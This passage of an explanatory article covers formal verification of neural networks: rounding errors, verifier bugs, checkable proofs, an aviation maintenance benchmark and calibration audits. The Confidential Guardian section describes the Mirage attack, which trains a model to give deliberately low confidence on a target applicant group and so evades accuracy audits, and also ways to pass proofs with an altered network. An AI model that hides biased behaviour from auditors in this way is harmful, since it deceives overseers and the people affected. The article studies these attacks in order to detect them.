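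Listing permitted synonyms for each word would define a region made of real texts. If 20 words in a sentence each had five alternatives, there would be $6^{20}$ versions of the sentence, about $4\times10^{15}$. A verifier could compute bounds that cover all of them, but someone would have to check that the substitutions preserve the meaning when combined.

Kekatos and colleagues found the same gap in automated fact-checking. These systems routinely match new claims to ones already checked, but none of the 121 works in the review gives a criterion for when two claims mean the same thing. Without one, a proof about "all paraphrases" can cover only the paraphrases that a particular program generated.

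### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Many verifiers treat a network as a function of real numbers, but computers store numbers with limited precision. In common 32-bit arithmetic, the numbers that can be stored near 100 million are 8 apart. Adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million therefore gives 0, although doing the subtraction first gives 1. Networks rarely contain such extreme numbers, but much smaller rounding errors can make a proof wrong for the program that runs if the proved bound only just meets its limit.

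Rounding also makes it hard to decide whether a verifier is right. In earlier competitions the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by a small tolerance, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample's input has to satisfy the limits exactly, and the organisers run it through one fixed version of the software. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets its points, but the result doesn't count against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software chosen as the reference.

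Verifiers also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 main track, the winner solved 3,164 tasks and had one incorrect result, while NeuralSAT solved 2,637 and had 94. The verifier nnenum had 58 incorrect results, and the newcomer Agate had 955. These counts don't separate false proofs from invalid or missing counterexamples. Agate's developer reports a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

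An error-free record is weaker evidence than it appears, because the organisers usually don't know the right answer. A false proof counts as correct unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for example, samples inputs, searches for the worst output, and reports a property as proved if it finds no violation. Its developer calls these reports unsound, yet it reported 115 properties of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks as proved with no recorded error. Vibecheck, which its authors built in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, came second overall, also with no recorded error. That record is a reason to trust Vibecheck in the same way that passing tests is a reason to trust any other program.

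One remedy is to test verifiers on problems with known answers, such as the SAT-based tasks and SoundnessBench. SoundnessBench contains hidden counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find.

### Proofs that another program can check

A verifier can also write down its reasoning so that a much simpler program can check it. Take the earlier example with two hidden neurons and a margin of $2.5-h_1-h_2$. In the branch where $h_1$ is off, the verifier knows that

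$$h_2 \le \frac{x_1-x_2}{2}+1, \qquad x_1\le 1, \qquad -x_2\le 1.$$

Adding the first inequality to half of each of the others gives $h_2\le 2$, so the margin is at least 0.5. The verifier records the weights 1, ½ and ½. A checker repeats this sum in exact fractions for every branch and confirms that the branches cover every case. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the weights, so a bug in the search can't make the checker accept a false proof.

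Proofs with thousands of branches take time to write and check. The competition doesn't require them yet, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring them as a long-term goal. Even a checked proof in exact fractions describes the ideal network rather than its rounded version.

Another remedy is to prove the verifier's method correct before anyone uses it. Suppose a programmer forgets the constant in the upper line of the triangle and writes $h\le z/2$ instead of $h\le z/2+1$ for an input between −2 and 2. At $z=2$ the neuron outputs 2, but the faulty rule allows at most 1. In the same example, the verifier would wrongly report a margin of at least 1.5, when the true minimum is 0.5.

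Singh, Sarita and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers*, built a tool called ProveSound to catch such mistakes. Let $f$ be an operation in the network, $f^\sharp$ the verifier's rule for it, and $\gamma(a)$ the set of values that a bound $a$ allows. The rule is sound if, for every set of values $c$ and every bound $a$,

$$c \subseteq \gamma(a) \;\Longrightarrow\; f(c) \subseteq \gamma\bigl(f^\sharp(a)\bigr).$$

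If the bounds going into the rule contain the true values, the bounds coming out must too. This is difficult to verify because it must hold for every network. ProveSound replaces the network with a small symbolic piece that stands for any place where the rule could apply, and a standard solver checks the resulting formulas. A successful check covers networks with any number of layers.

ProveSound checks rules written in a special language, but not the large software libraries that implement them. A coding mistake in those libraries can therefore still produce a false proof from a sound rule. Checking each proof separately would catch such a mistake.

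### An aircraft maintenance network

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace studied how these methods could support the approval of aircraft systems. The results appeared in 2023 in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*. According to EASA, the project addressed the agency's requirements on the stability of learning algorithms and trained models. Its practical example was a network that estimates a part's *remaining useful life*, or how long the part will last before it fails.

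Collins had already given the verification competition three convolutional networks for this task. Ladner and colleagues don't say whether they are the ones in the EASA project, but they show what verification can contribute. They have between 60,000 and 262,000 parameters, and their inputs are 400 to 800 sensor readings taken over time. The benchmark contains three kinds of property:

- **Robustness.** The estimate must stay stable when between 2 and 16 readings change by 5% to 40%.
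- **Monotonicity.** The estimate must move in the expected direction when readings shift by 5% to 20%. More vibration, for example, should not lengthen a part's predicted life.
- **If-then rules.** When the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

In 2026, seven tools solved all 62 tasks, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. Each counterexample gives an engineer actual readings on which the network breaks a requirement.

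As with classifiers, these proofs don't show that the estimates are accurate. Checking accuracy requires tests on parts whose true life is known. The robustness and monotonicity proofs also apply only around points drawn at random from a test set, so that sample determines which conditions they cover.

The networks output a single number with no measure of confidence. To state that a bearing has a 90% probability of lasting between 80 and 120 flights, Collins would need records of bearings that ran until they failed. Such records are scarce because preventive maintenance replaces parts before they fail.

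### Proving that a confidence came from a tested model

Cryptography can give a different kind of proof, about whether a company reports its network's confidence honestly. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) considers a lender that wants to avoid certain applicants without openly rejecting them. The lender lowers the network's confidence for that group, labels the applicants "uncertain" and sends them through a long review.

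The Mirage attack trains the network normally on inputs outside the chosen group. On inputs inside the group, it trains the network to give the right label a probability of only $\varepsilon+(1-\varepsilon)/C$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $\varepsilon$ is a small number. With two classes and $\varepsilon=0.2$, this is 0.6. The right label is still slightly more probable than any other, so an audit of accuracy doesn't detect the attack. In the Credit data, the targets were people under 35 with low credit scores who wanted a home-improvement loan, about 2% of the applicants.

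| Data | Accuracy before and after | ECE before and after | Proof time per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit (loan repayment) | 91.7% / 91.8% | 0.9% / 2.9% | 0.42 s |
| Adult (income) | 85.0% / 84.9% | 1.1% / 2.3% | 0.73 s |
| UTKFace (age from a photograph) | 56.9% / 57.0% | 6.7% / 17.3% | 333 s |

The attack raises the calibration error, so an auditor could detect it by measuring calibration. But the lender won't hand over its network, and it could run a different, honest network during the audit. Rabanser and colleagues solve this with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

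1. The lender publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the network's weights without disclosing them.
2. The auditor supplies labelled reference examples.
3. The lender proves that it ran the committed network on each example, sorted the confidences into bins correctly and computed the gap in each bin.
4. The auditor learns only whether every gap is below an agreed limit.

The lender can later prove that the confidence it gives a customer came from the same network, but that proof alone would not be enough. Rabanser and colleagues show that anyone can add neurons to shift a network's logits inside a chosen region while leaving all other outputs unchanged. The lender could run a network altered in this way and still give a valid proof, so the calibration test is essential.

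The time and communication required limit the method to small networks for now. A thousand reference examples would take about seven minutes for the Credit network, but nearly four days and 1.3 terabytes of communication for the face network, a ResNet-50. The time for the face network is an estimate.

The cryptography guarantees that the lender ran the test correctly, but the confidence can still be wrong. Whether the result holds for new customers depends on the reference data, as in any test. When Rabanser and colleagues removed examples of the targeted applicants from those data, the attack became much harder to detect. The audit can also pass if overconfidence about other applicants in the same bin cancels the underconfidence about the targeted ones. A failed audit doesn't prove dishonesty, because networks are often miscalibrated by accident.

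### The dispute over guarantees about the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes extending proofs to the world outside the network by combining three components: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification in that model. The guarantee can be quantitative, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. For confidence, the world model would provide the probability of each label for each input, which the network's weights do not contain. Calibration would then be a mathematical statement that a verifier could in principle prove.

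Sceptics reply that the difficulty has only moved to the world model. Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), argues that proofs apply to symbols rather than to the physical world, and that sufficiently accurate models don't exist for most of the serious dangers. Even a small error in the model can greatly weaken a guarantee. Suppose a verifier proves that a detector is confidently wrong on at most one frame in a million, but the world model's probabilities can be off by up to 0.01. The proof then guarantees a real-world rate of only about 1 in 100. Confirming the one-in-a-million rate directly would take millions of random tests, after which the proof would add little.

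One answer is for the model to allow a range of probabilities instead of a single exact one. The verifier can then prove the property for the whole range. In the street example, the model might specify only that between 50% and 95% of upright shapes are people. The detector's confidence of 0.9 is then provably within 0.4 of the true share on both streets, but that guarantee is too weak for deciding whether a car should brake. A narrower range would be more useful, but engineers would need labelled frames from both streets to justify it.

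Another answer is to choose a specification that doesn't depend on confidence. An engineer could require the car to stop in time for every upright shape, whatever probability the detector gives it. The proof would then need a model of the brakes and the road, which can be modelled with physics much better than who is walking down a street. But the car would also stop for every mannequin in its path, and avoiding those stops would again require a detector with reliable confidence.
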